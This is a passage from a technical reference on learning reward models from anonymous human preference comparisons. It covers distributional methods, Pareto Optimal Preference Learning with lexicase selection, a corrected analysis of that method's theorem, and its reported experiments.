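| Mean-and-variance, original | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean-and-variance, revised | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |

The original version detected divisive pairs only slightly better than chance and was much worse than Bradley-Terry at predicting which answer people preferred. This test is more realistic than the HH-RLHF one, where the researchers deliberately mixed two criteria.

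Zhang and colleagues' revision treats the two scores as correlated during training instead of independent, with a stronger correlation when more raters called the pair a tie. It also uses the ties themselves and whether each preference was slight or significant, both of which the original leaves out. Accuracy recovered fully, but because several things changed at once, it's hard to know how much the correlation contributed. On HelpSteer2, a model trained directly on raters' 1-to-5 scores detected divisive pairs best, at 0.65.

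Comparisons alone don't determine the spreads. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all predicted vote shares unchanged. Applying either change to the whole dataset doesn't affect r² or the order of the low quantiles. However, raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own constant and multiplier. These differences could change r² because it pools answers to different prompts.

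Fang and colleagues prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of its score. The labels record whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 16% chance of exceeding the second, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. With chances of 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The method outperformed its rivals on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In those experiments, other reward models or AI judges supplied the labels, so the scale reflected the judges' opinions rather than how much people differ.

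### The shape of the spread

A normal distribution is symmetric, which can make a benefit look like a risk. In the original college example, the grant information has a mean utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, because a minority gains so much from it. A normal distribution with these values has a low quantile of about −9, although nobody loses more than 1 from the information.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, remove the fixed shape of the distribution. They also criticise the categorical version, whose detail depends on the number of score levels. Their model turns random noise into a score in several steps, and repeating this 32 times gives a sample that can have any shape. They compared the samples with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. The predicted scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at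 most one point, and for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high ratings. The predictions therefore loosely follow real disagreement. The model in this check had also learned from direct ratings, which contain more information about spread than comparisons do.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) extends the categorical approach to language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Its loss gives no credit for a tie between the two answers' scores, whereas the original loss gives half credit. The difference matters when two answers are equally good and raters choose between them at random. The original loss is then minimised if both answers always get the same score. The newer loss penalises that tie, so its best fit includes some spread in the scores even though the raters don't disagree about quality.

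### Ways of being cautious

Other recent work uses the spread to stop policy training from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives each answer a normal distribution and penalizes the answer when its distribution overlaps heavily with those of other answers. Policies trained this way kept improving for longer than those trained on a single-score reward. The paper also checks the uncertainty measure by reversing some of the training labels. Uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell.

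Sun and colleagues treat the spread as a sign of noisy labels or unfamiliar prompts. But Saravanan and colleagues showed that anonymous comparisons cannot separate noise from lasting disagreement, so the penalty may also steer a policy away from answers that one group values and another dislikes.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for cautious scoring:

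cautious score = −t × log(the average of exp(−r/t) over the spread)

The cautious score is close to the mean when t is large and close to the worst score when t is small. For example, an answer that scores 2 for half the people and −2 for the rest has a mean of 0, but its cautious score is −0.2 at t = 10 and −1.3 at t = 1. Several earlier rules, such as taking the lowest score in an ensemble or subtracting a multiple of the variance, are limits or approximations of this formula.

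Choosing answers by a low quantile of their scores doesn't always protect the group with the most at stake. In the college example, even with the exact distribution, the low quantile is −1 for showing the grant information and 0 for leaving it out, so the rule leaves it out. If we instead set each person's utility to 0 when the information is shown, leaving it out is worth 1 to most users and −10 to the low-income students, so the rule shows it. Both descriptions produce the same comparisons, so the outcome depends on the choice of baseline.

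Measured gains from caution have also been small since the jailbreak test. Wang and colleagues ranked candidate answers by the mean score minus 0.4 standard deviations instead of the mean alone, and their model's choices improved by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. But their benchmarks credit only one best answer per question, so they can't be used to tell whether caution protects people who disagree about which answer is best.

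## Pareto Optimal Preference Learning: the algorithm and its theorem

Distributional preference learning can show that an answer is divisive, but it can't link one person's opinions about different answers. Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, the method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, keeps those opinions together by searching for reward functions that each score every option. It works from anonymous comparisons and doesn't require developers to know how many hidden groups there are.

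The method treats every comparison as a separate objective. No reward function can pass both "right side over left" and "left side over right". A search for functions that nothing dominates should therefore find some that pass one and some that pass the other. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues support this idea with a theorem: if nobody makes mistakes, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal. As stated, the theorem is not quite true. It needs an extra condition on who judged what, and even then a Pareto-optimal reward function need not belong to any real group. (The small worked examples in this section, and the conclusions drawn from them, are this reference's own analysis unless the text names a source.)

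### The algorithm

The method keeps a population of candidates, which can be reward functions or policies, and improves it over many generations.

1. Create p random candidates.
2. Put the comparisons in a random order.
3. Take the first comparison and remove every candidate that fails it. Then apply the next comparison to the candidates that remain, and so on.
4. If no remaining candidate passes a comparison, skip it and keep them all.
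5. Stop when one candidate remains or the comparisons run out. If several remain, pick one at random. Copy the winner into a new population.
6. Restore the full pool and go back to step 2 with a fresh random order, until the new population has p members.
7. Add random noise to the parameters of each member of the new population, and start the next generation from step 2.

Steps 2 to 6 are lexicase selection. Lee Spector, who also helped develop Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, introduced it in 2012 for evolving computer programs, where each objective was a test that a program should pass. The name refers to lexicographic, or dictionary, order, in which the second letter of a word matters only among words with the same first letter. Likewise, the second comparison matters only among candidates that survived the first.

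The robot example from earlier shows how the filter works. Candidates P, Q and S all pass comparisons 1 and 2. Only Q passes 3 (right side over left), and only S passes 4 (left over right). If the random order is 2, 4, 1, 3, all three candidates pass comparison 2 and only S passes comparison 4, so S wins. The winner depends on whether 3 or 4 comes first, so Q and S each win half the time and P never wins.

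Step 4 handles contradictions. Once comparison 4 has removed every candidate that favours the right side, comparison 3 would empty the pool, so the algorithm skips it. The next selection may apply the two comparisons in the opposite order, so one population can hold both kinds of candidate.

The noise in step 7 is the only source of new candidates after the start. Most random changes make a candidate worse, and the next round of filtering tends to remove those candidates. A change that lets a candidate pass an extra comparison can spread. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues list this reliance on random variation as a limitation because the search does not use gradients, which ordinary training uses to work out how to adjust each parameter.

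The pseudocode in the paper differs from these steps in two places. It never restores the pool between selections, so each selection would draw only on what the previous one left. It also adds the noise to that leftover pool instead of to the new population. Both look like mistakes in the write-up. Standard lexicase selection, as described in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, starts every selection from the whole population.

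### Reward functions, policies and soft passing

The developer still has to train a policy on each candidate reward function that will be used, but can skip this step if the candidates are policies.

Random search works poorly with billions of parameters, so in their tests Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues changed only the last layer of a neural network. For language models, they started from an existing reward model and evolved a population of 1,000 versions of its last layer over 100 generations. They then drew 100 reward functions at random from the final population. For a simple grid world, they started from policies that imitated demonstrations, and each selection step used a batch of 64 comparisons instead of the whole dataset.

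People in the same group can also disagree by mistake. The paper describes a softer filter that allows for this, in which a candidate's probability of passing a comparison depends on how likely the recorded choice is under that candidate. If this probability follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10, a reward function that scores the preferred option 0.1 higher passes 73% of the time, and one that scores it 0.1 lower passes 27% of the time. A single misclick therefore no longer removes every candidate that ranks the pair correctly.

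The drawback of the soft filter is that candidates can survive by chance. P gives equal rewards to the two sides of comparisons 3 and 4, so it passes each of them half the time and will sometimes be selected, even though Q and S both dominate it. The guarantees below hold only for the strict filter.

### Which candidates lexicase selection can reach

La Cava and colleagues proved that a candidate can win a selection only if nothing in the pool dominates it and it is at least tied for best on some objective. If m dominates n, then m survives every filter that n survives, and n drops out by the time selection reaches an objective on which m does better. The winner must also be at least tied for best on some objective, because the first filter keeps only the candidates that are best on its objective.

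When objectives have graded scores, this rules out many compromises. Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024), in *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives*, give the example of someone choosing a car for quality and price. Most buyers want something in the middle, but lexicase selection would offer only the best car or the cheapest one. Even a program that ties for best on a test, and that no other program dominates, may have no chance of selection, as La Cava and colleagues show in an example with five programs and four tests.

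Compromises do better when every objective is pass or fail. With a strict filter, every undominated candidate in the pool then has some chance of selection. Suppose the comparisons that such a candidate passes happen to come first. Only candidates that pass all of them survive, and no survivor can pass any further comparison, since it would then dominate the original candidate. That candidate therefore stays in the pool to the end, at worst tied with others that pass exactly the same comparisons.

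For example, suppose one specialist passes comparisons 1 and 2, another passes 3 and 4, and a compromise passes 2 and 3. If comparison 1 comes first, the first specialist wins. If 2 comes first, the first specialist and the compromise survive, and the specialist wins if 1 comes before 3, while the compromise wins if 3 comes before 1. Across all orders, each specialist has a 3/8 chance of winning and the compromise has a 1/4 chance.

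These chances are easy to work out by hand for a few candidates. For large pools there is probably no fast exact method, because the problem is NP-hard (*Calculating lexicase selection probabilities is NP-Hard*, 2023) and nobody knows a fast exact method for any NP-hard problem. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) avoids the repeated filtering. It uses pairwise comparisons to find the candidates on the boundary of the Pareto set, then assigns each one a probability.

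### Small groups can drop out

A candidate with a low chance of selection can disappear from the population. If nine-tenths of the comparisons about sides come from right-handers, Q wins 90% of selections and S wins 10%. Let q be a candidate's chance of winning one selection. Shahbandegan and Dolson use this formula for the chance that it lasts G generations in a population of size p:

survival = (1 − (1 − q)^p)^G

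The formula assumes that the rest of the population stays the same and that noise doesn't recreate a lost candidate. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used 100 candidates and 100 generations in a synthetic test. With those settings, a candidate needs q of about 5% for an even chance of surviving to the end. With 1,000 candidates, as in their language model test, it needs only about 0.5%. A candidate with q = 1% would almost certainly disappear from the smaller population but survive in the larger one.

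Shahbandegan and Dolson checked the formula against an earlier experiment with 100 objectives, in which improving on one objective made a candidate worse on all the others. After 50,000 generations with 512 candidates, lexicase selection retained top performers on about 40 of the objectives, which fits the formula's estimates of 35 to 46 well. Non-dominated sorting, which ranks candidates directly by dominance, retained them on about 90. Shahbandegan and Dolson therefore recommend considering the number of conflicting objectives when choosing the population size.

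Batches put small groups at a disadvantage. If a group supplied 1% of the comparisons, a random batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none of them. In those generations, selection does not favour the group's reward function over candidates that suit everyone else.

Lexicase selection also guarantees only that no candidate in the current pool dominates the winner. If the robot's pool contained only copies of P, P would win every time. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect a large population to keep finding better candidates over the generations, but leave open under what conditions the result would be Pareto-optimal among all possible candidates.

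### The theorem and its proof

The paper gives five definitions before its theorem. The first three are already familiar: passing a comparison (Definition 1); the strict version of Pareto-optimality, which requires a comparison that only one policy passes (Definition 2); and hidden groups (Definition 3). Definition 4 defines a group's optimal policy as the best policy under the group's true reward function.

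Under Definition 5, two comparisons are contradictory if any policy that fits both is less likely, after regularisation, than a policy that fits only one. Regularisation penalises complicated or extreme parameters, so two comparisons can be contradictory without being exact opposites. Suppose one person preferred the right side when the robot was holding a red cup, and another preferred the left side when it was holding a blue one. A policy could satisfy both by choosing the side based on the colour. But a strong enough penalty would make that policy less likely than one that always uses the same side, and under the paper's approach this would be a sign that the two people belong to different groups.

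By Theorem 1, if there is no noise, every policy that is optimal for some group is Pareto-optimal among all possible policies, with all the groups' comparisons as objectives. The proof is by contradiction. A group's optimal policy passes every comparison that fits the group's values. If it weren't Pareto-optimal, some other policy would do at least as well on every comparison, including the group's own. That other policy would then be the group's optimal policy, which contradicts the assumption.

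The theorem can't be using Definition 2, and its proof relies on the standard definition. Among all possible policies, any policy that passes a comparison has a slightly altered version that passes it too. No comparison is therefore passed by only one policy, so no policy would be Pareto-optimal under Definition 2. Even in a small set, Definition 2 excludes useful candidates. In the earlier example, where the three candidates pass comparisons 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3, none meets the definition, yet lexicase selection picks each a third of the time.

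The first step of the proof also fails for some policies. Suppose a person prefers shorter paths to a door and records all three comparisons between a short, a medium and a long path. The optimal policy always takes the short path, so it gives the other two probability zero and fails the comparison of medium over long. A policy that takes the short, medium and long paths 70%, 20% and 10% of the time passes all three comparisons and dominates the optimal one, although it is slower on average. Requiring some randomness solves this. If each path's probability is proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its reward, the policy ranks the paths exactly as the person does.

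Definitions 3 and 4 also don't fit together perfectly, because two people in the same group can have different optimal policies. For example, two people might both rank A above B and B above C, but one values them at 10, 8 and 0 and the other at 10, 2 and 0. Given a choice between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, the first person should take B and the second should toss the coin.

None of this affects the theorem if it is about reward functions that rank options and uses the standard definition of Pareto-optimality. If nobody makes mistakes, a group's true reward function passes all of the group's own comparisons, but the last step of the proof is still a problem.

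### A group's true ranking can be missing

Suppose group 1 ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, and group 2 ranks them C, B, A. The developers ask group 1 only about A and B, and group 2 only about B and C. Nobody makes a mistake, so the pooled preferences are A over B and C over B.

| Ranking | A over B | C over B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (group 1) | pass | fail |
| C, B, A (group 2) | fail | pass |
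| C, A, B (nobody) | pass | pass |
| A, C, B (nobody) | pass | pass |

The ranking C, A, B passes both comparisons, so it dominates the true rankings of groups 1 and 2. Only the two rankings that nobody holds are Pareto-optimal, and lexicase selection over all possible rankings would pick each of them half the time. More answers from the same people to the same questions wouldn't change this.

The proof fails at the claim that a policy or reward function must be optimal for the group if it does at least as well on every comparison. The ranking C, A, B does as well as group 1's own ranking on the one question that group 1 answered, but it puts C first, which group 1 would have objected to if asked.

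The proof works if each group has recorded its own preference on every pair where its ranking fails someone else's comparison. In the example, group 1's ranking fails the comparison C over B, so someone in group 1 must have recorded B over C. Suppose some reward function dominates a group's true one. It must pass every comparison the true function passes and at least one that the true function fails, say x over y. The group prefers y to x and has recorded this, so the dominating function must also pass y over x, which is impossible because it already ranks x above y.

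This version also assumes that groups have strict rankings. If some people don't care which side the robot uses, their true reward function is P, which Q and S dominate. Leaving out P does little harm, since either Q or S serves these people just as well.

The condition is hard to meet in practice. In PRISM, no two people judge the same pair, so the data never shows two groups' choices on the same pair. If every pair of answers in a dataset is new and has only one judge, a reward function that can give each answer any score can memorise every choice. It then dominates the true reward function of any group that disagrees with even one recorded choice. With such data, the method can find groups only because its reward functions are too limited to memorise everything.

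### Rankings that nobody holds

Full coverage creates the opposite problem. If both groups judge all three pairs, the pool contains both orderings of each pair, and all six strict rankings are Pareto-optimal, as noted earlier. If the groups also supply equally many comparisons, lexicase selection over these six rankings picks each with probability 1/6, because swapping the names of the options leaves the set of comparisons unchanged.

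The result is worse for the smaller group when the groups differ in size. The table shows the chances in a large pool where every pair comes up equally often.

| Ranking | Held by | Equal groups | Group 1 is 70%, group 2 is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Group 1 | 16.7% | 39.2% |
| A, C, B | Nobody | 16.7% | 16.8% |
| B, A, C | Nobody | 16.7% | 16.8% |
| B, C, A | Nobody | 16.7% | 11.2% |
| C, A, B | Nobody | 16.7% | 11.2% |
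| C, B, A | Group 2 | 16.7% | 4.8% |

Group 2 includes 30% of the people, but the filter selects its ranking less than 5% of the time, the lowest rate in the table. The filter selects this ranking only if it draws two or three decisive comparisons in a row from group 2. A mixture of comparisons from both groups produces one of the four rankings that nobody holds, and mixtures are common because the comparisons don't record who made them. By the survival formula, group 2's ranking would have only about an even chance of lasting 100 generations in a population of 100.

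If rewards are unrestricted, comparisons can remove a strict ranking from the Pareto set only through uncontested pairs, which have recorded comparisons in just one direction. On a contested pair, every strict ranking satisfies the comparisons in one direction and violates those in the other. Reversing the pair therefore violates comparisons that the original ranking satisfied, so the new ranking can't dominate the original. If everyone agrees on a pair, changing a ranking to match them satisfies a comparison that the original violated, possibly without violating any that it satisfied.

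A Pareto-optimal ranking can violate a preference that everyone shares. Suppose half the people rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. Everyone prefers A to B, but the ranking B, C, A is still Pareto-optimal. It satisfies the first half's preference for B over C and the second half's preference for C over A, and any ranking that satisfies both must put B above A. If every pair comes up equally often, lexicase selection picks this ranking one time in 12. A Bradley-Terry fit with unrestricted rewards would always rank A above B here, so on this point the averaged reward is safer than some members of the Pareto-optimal set.

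Mistakes make the Pareto set larger still, because a single misclick can turn an uncontested pair into a contested one. In the last example, four of the six rankings are Pareto-optimal. If one person accidentally records B over A, all six become Pareto-optimal, even if a million others recorded A over B. This is because domination depends on which comparisons a candidate passes, not on how many people made each one. If 100 people agree on a pair but each has a 5% chance of recording the wrong choice, the pair has only a 0.6% chance of staying uncontested.

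Lexicase selection is less sensitive to mistakes than the Pareto set itself. If one misclick contradicts 1,000 correct comparisons of the same pair, it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of coming before all of them in a random order, so it rarely affects the selection. But one honest comparison from a tiny minority is just as unlikely to affect it, and nothing in the algorithm distinguishes that comparison from a misclick.

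### Restricting the reward functions

The examples so far allow every ranking, but practical reward functions are more limited. For example, the earlier reward with a single weighted feature, where the feature is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, allows only the strict rankings A, B, C and C, B, A. If both groups judge all three pairs, the Pareto set now contains exactly the two groups' real rankings. The restriction also fixes the problem in the coverage example, because it rules out the two rankings that dominated the groups' own.

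The restriction has to fit people's preferences, though. For example, no weight can represent someone who likes B best. More features allow more opinions, but also more rankings that nobody holds. A weighted sum of d features can satisfy any d comparisons, unless some of them happen to align or directly contradict each other. So the restriction starts to rule out combinations of comparisons only when there are more comparisons than features. Regularisation can help with fewer comparisons, by making a complicated mixture of two groups' views less likely than either view alone, but the paper doesn't prove that it removes the right candidates.

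*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) restricts the reward functions much more heavily. Its method represents each stretch of behaviour as a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected stretch's list from the preferred one's. It then finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. A user's reward function is a weighted combination of those directions and their opposites, with weights that come from a few of the user's own comparisons.

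The tests used simulated users who each cared about one objective. In a task where a robot arm could reach for four different goals, the version that learned from anonymous comparisons predicted 93.5% of users' further choices correctly, compared with 54.7% for a single averaged reward. In a kitchen task with four possible chores, it predicted 72.2%, compared with 55.3%. But policies trained on those kitchen rewards did the right chore only 4.6% of the time, compared with 66.1% when training used the annotators' identities. A few shared directions can therefore predict choices without being good enough to train a policy. Developers also have to choose the number of directions in advance.

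### Letting the user choose

Rankings that nobody holds may not matter if each user picks from the set by answering a few questions. If the set contains the user's ranking, the user makes no mistakes, and each question splits the remaining candidates in half, ten answers are enough to find that ranking among 1,000. Doubling the set adds only one question. With the six rankings of A, B and C, three answers are always enough.

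*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) supports this approach with results on large, realistic tasks. Giving equal weight to all members of an ensemble was less accurate than using a single well-chosen member. The paper's method gives more weight to the members that best fit a small set of labelled examples from the new user or task, without retraining. Kalra and colleagues use the same technique to set their weights. They also point out that Pareto Optimal Preference Learning produces only a set of candidates, so adapting to the user is a separate step.

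Asking the user doesn't help a developer who wants to check that an answer is acceptable to every group. That check uses the whole set of reward functions, and each invented ranking can change the result.

It can't recover a missing ranking either, although the damage is sometimes small. In the coverage example, a user from group 1 would choose A, C, B over C, A, B. That ranking has the last two options in the wrong order but the right favourite, so the system would still offer A. The damage is greater if group 1, which again ranks A, B, C, recorded only B over C, and group 2 recorded B over A. Every Pareto-optimal ranking then puts B first, so users from group 1 would get B instead of A however many questions they answered.

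## What the tests of Pareto Optimal Preference Learning found

A set of reward functions with gaps and spurious members could still be useful if it includes functions that suit real groups. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested this in four settings: an artificial utility function, a grid world with two doors, a simulated robot arm and the scoring of chatbot replies. In the first two, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning found what both groups wanted, while the rival method found what only one wanted. In the chatbot setting, it gave harmful replies the higher score less often than an averaged reward did, but most of that gain didn't depend on keeping a set of reward functions.

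### A utility with a jump

The simplest test reuses a synthetic example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which options are numbers from 0 to 1 and people disagree only about options of 0.8 or more. Half the people are enthusiasts, who value those options at double their number and always prefer the higher of two options. The other half are sceptics, who get nothing from those options and prefer anything below 0.8 to any of those.

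Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues changed the earlier code so that the same person judges both options in a comparison. They started from a randomly initialised neural network with no pretraining, to avoid biasing the candidates towards either group.

The baseline was Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx), which also produces many reward functions. B-REx assumes that a single true reward function lies behind all the comparisons, and it samples candidates in proportion to their probability under the Bradley-Terry model. It samples by random walk, making a small random change to the current function at each step. If the change makes the recorded comparisons more probable, B-REx accepts it. If the change makes them half as probable, B-REx accepts it half the time. The functions it visits form the set.

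B-REx's functions differ only because limited data leave some doubt about the one true reward, and this doubt shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If one function fits better than another by 0.01 per comparison in log probability, it is nearly 800 million times more probable after 2,048 comparisons, the batch size in this test. Another reason to expect B-REx to miss a group is that, when only the last layer varies, the Bradley-Terry log probability is a concave function of the weights and so has a single peak. There is no second peak for a second group unless B-REx uses a prior that favors some weights over others or restricts their size.

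The results were consistent with this. B-REx's functions clustered around the enthusiasts' preferences. The functions from Pareto Optimal Preference Learning all rose up to 0.8, then some kept rising and others dropped.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute B-REx's failure to the Bradley-Terry assumption. This assumption explains why B-REx settled on one kind of function, but not why it settled on the enthusiasts' kind. With equal groups, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts the disputed options near the middle of the ranking, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' fit did. The length of the random walk (10,000 steps) or its other settings may have contributed, although changing the confidence parameter β made little difference.

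### Choosing a function for a group

The method learns without group labels, and the finished functions aren't labeled by group. The evaluation does need group labels, because Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose the function for each group that best matched a sample of comparisons from that group alone. The sample was 2% the size of the training set.

In this example, a few comparisons are usually enough to include a pair the groups disagree on. They disagree on pairs with one option on each side of 0.8, which make up 32% of random pairs. A sample of five comparisons has a 15% chance of containing no such pair, and a sample of ten has a 2% chance. A sample of 2% of a batch of 2,048 would contain 41 comparisons.

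Both methods found a suitable function for the enthusiasts, but only Pareto Optimal Preference Learning found one for the sceptics. More comparisons from sceptics would not have helped B-REx, because its set contained no function that suited them.

The paper doesn't test an averaged reward here, but we can work out how one would do. The averaged reward is highest just below 0.8, where the Borda count peaks, so a system that always offers the option with the highest reward would offer one just below 0.8.

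| Reward function used | Option offered | Worth to sceptics | Worth to enthusiasts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged reward | just below 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Enthusiasts' reward for everyone | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Each group's own reward | just below 0.8 or 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.4 |

Using a separate function for each group raises the average from 0.8 to 1.4. The whole gain goes to the enthusiasts, because the sceptics already get their favourite option from the averaged reward.

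A developer with 41 labelled comparisons from one group could fit a reward function to them directly and ignore the anonymous pool. That might work well when the options lie on a single line, but it probably wouldn't with chatbot replies, where the pool should help more. Comparisons with B-REx and with the baseline in the next test don't show how much the pool adds to the labelled sample.

Choosing from a finished set also means that a user who falls between two known groups gets only the nearest match. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an alternative called PAL that learns a shared space of preferences along with reward functions for individuals or subgroups. PAL can adapt to a new user from a few examples, and its shared space has room for users who fall between groups.

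### Two doors

The second test evolves policies directly, without reward functions. In a grid world, an agent has to reach a goal tile as fast as possible through one of two doors. One group wants it to use the top door and the other wants the bottom one.

Simulated annotators compared stretches of behaviour using a regret model, which assumes that people judge a stretch by how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. The more common assumption is that people add up the rewards collected along the stretch. The two assumptions can lead to different judgements. For example, an agent that walks towards the right door and one that walks into a wall may both have collected no reward when the recording stops, but only the first is acting as the best policy would. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used this test partly to see whether their method depends on which assumption holds.

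The baseline builds on Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which fits a policy to comparisons using the same regret model. For each stretch, CPL multiplies the probabilities the policy gives to the actions taken. If the product is 0.02 for the preferred stretch and 0.01 for the other, the simplest version predicts the recorded choice with probability 0.02/0.03, or 67%. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices more probable. One run gives only one policy, so the researchers ran CPL 500 times and called the result Multi-CPL.

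Both methods started from a network trained to imitate demonstrations and changed only its last layer. Each Multi-CPL model got 20 iterations of gradient training, while Pareto Optimal Preference Learning ran for 1,000 steps of selection and random change. Their total running times were about the same. For each group, the researchers then kept the ten policies that suited it best and mapped where the agent went under those policies.

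Pareto Optimal Preference Learning produced policies that used each group's preferred door. Multi-CPL's set lacked the best policy for one group, even with 500 policies. This is good evidence that repeating an ordinary fit doesn't uncover hidden groups. All 500 runs optimize the same objective from the same starting point, so they differ only by chance.

The result is weaker evidence of how the method compares with rivals designed to separate groups. The maps also show which door the policies favoured but give no success rates. The search was small because the last layer connects 128 nodes to seven possible actions, which gave evolution only about 900 numbers to adjust.

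The paper also proposes a way to turn a set of policies into one fair policy. In each situation, the agent takes the action whose 10th-percentile probability across the set is highest, so that it avoids actions that some group's policy would rarely take. This rule can fail when there are two doors. Suppose half the policies go up with probability 80%, down with 5% and stay put with 15%, and the other half swap the probabilities for up and down. The 10th percentile is then 5% for going up, 5% for going down and 15% for staying put, so the agent stays put and never reaches either door.

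### Speed or safety

A February 2025 revision of the paper adds a test with a simulated robot arm, in which one group wants speed and another wants safety. The revision presents the results only as graphs, so it is hard to say how large any advantage was.

The disagreement about the arm's speed allows a compromise, since the arm can move at a moderate speed, whereas the one about doors has no middle option. The aim was still to serve each group separately, and lexicase selection suits that aim because it tends to favour specialists over compromises. This tendency could be a drawback if a third group wanted moderate speed.

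### Harmful and harmless replies

The last test is the only one that uses human comparisons and the only one that includes an averaged reward. It repeats Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, which mixed helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared 100 functions from their evolved population with a set from B-REx. The functions in both sets differ only in the last layer of the existing reward model. For B-REx, they ran a random walk of 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th function from the rest, which left 9,750 functions.

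The two measures are the same as in the original experiment, and the counts in brackets are out of 187 pairs.

| Reward | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged reward | 25.1% (47) | 68.2% |
| B-REx, mean of the set | 28.3% (53) | 67.5% |
| B-REx, 10th percentile | 27.8% (52) | 50.4% |
| Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, mean of the set | 17.6% (33) | 66.1% |
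| Pareto Optimal Preference Learning, 10th percentile | 15.0% (28) | 65.7% |
| Categorical distribution, 1st percentile | 13.4% (25) | 66.2% |

Compared with the averaged reward, the mean of the evolved set preferred the harmful reply in 14 fewer pairs and lost 2.1 points of helpfulness accuracy. That is a good trade, because a developer who got the same reduction by using the harmlessness-only reward for a random 35% of pairs and the averaged reward for the rest would lose more than six points. Some of the gain could be luck, though, since the two rates differ by about 1.8 standard errors if we treat them as independent samples. A pair-by-pair analysis could be more decisive, because both rewards scored the same replies.

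It is less clear that the gain comes from having a set. The mean of the set is also an average, taken after learning instead of before, and it is a single reward function of the same form as the ordinary one. Each of the 100 functions scores a reply with its own weighted sum of the same features, so averaging their scores is the same as averaging their weights. A developer could discard the set, keep the averaged weights and still get 17.6%. The paper credits the diversity of the population, which may have helped the search. But the advantage over the ordinary averaged reward can't come from keeping different views apart, because the mean merges them again.

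Only the 10th percentile uses the differences between the functions. Using it means rating a reply by roughly the tenth-lowest of its 100 scores, which reduced harmful choices from 33 to 28. A low quantile helped the categorical distribution much more, but that was the 1st percentile, which is more cautious, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. The final counts of 28 and 25 are also too close to show which method is better.

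Caution barely helped B-REx, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell to chance. This supports the view that its reward functions vary for reasons unrelated to the two criteria.

### The missing zero points

Low percentiles also depend on each function's zero point, which comparisons don't fix and which can differ from prompt to prompt. Shifting all of one function's scores for a prompt can reverse a cautious choice without changing which comparisons the function passes. Suppose a set contains two functions, one for each criterion:

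| | Safe reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness function | 0 | 2 |
| Harmlessness function | 1 | −1 |
| Lowest score | 0 | −1 |
| Lowest score after subtracting 3 from the helpfulness function | −3 | −1 |

The safe reply's lowest score is higher than the harmful reply's at first, but lower after the subtraction. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. Under mild conditions, a rule for combining groups' rewards can always give the same ranking despite such shifts only if it is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. That excludes percentiles and the worst-off group's reward.

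The median adjustment that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use gives each reward function one zero point for the whole dataset rather than one for each prompt. It also doesn't set the scale of the scores. Multiplying a function's scores by ten doesn't change which comparisons it passes, but it gives the function ten times the influence on the mean. The results for both the mean and the 10th percentile therefore depend partly on how large the weights grew during evolution.

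### What the chatbot test leaves open

The original goal was to find a good reward function for each hidden group. This could be tested on the chatbot data by comparing the evolved set with Siththaranjan and colleagues' helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models. If the set contains a good function for each criterion, a few labelled comparisons should be enough to find functions that do nearly as well as those models. The paper's table reports only the mean and the 10th percentile, so it doesn't show whether the set would pass this test.

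The experiment also uses the rewards only to score replies, not to train a chatbot. That matters because rewards that predict choices fairly well can still produce poor policies, as they did in Kalra and colleagues' kitchen task.

### Cost

The method's clearest practical advantage is that developers can quickly apply it to an existing reward model. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report that this takes under an hour on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor for a 7-billion-parameter model. With distributional preference learning, developers have to train a new reward model with different outputs and choose the shape of the distribution or the score levels in advance.

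The method takes little compute because it changes only the last layer of the Llama-2-7B reward model, which has 4,096 of the model's nearly 7 billion weights. The large network needs to process each reply only once, and each candidate can then score the reply with a short calculation. The hour doesn't include training the original reward model, or training a policy on each reward function that a developer wants to use.

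Evolving only the last layer also limits what the method can find. Every candidate uses features from a network trained to produce a single score. If those features don't capture a difference between two replies, no choice of last-layer weights can recover it. Evolving more layers would let the candidates change the features, but would probably require the gradients that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest adding in future work.

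### Later work

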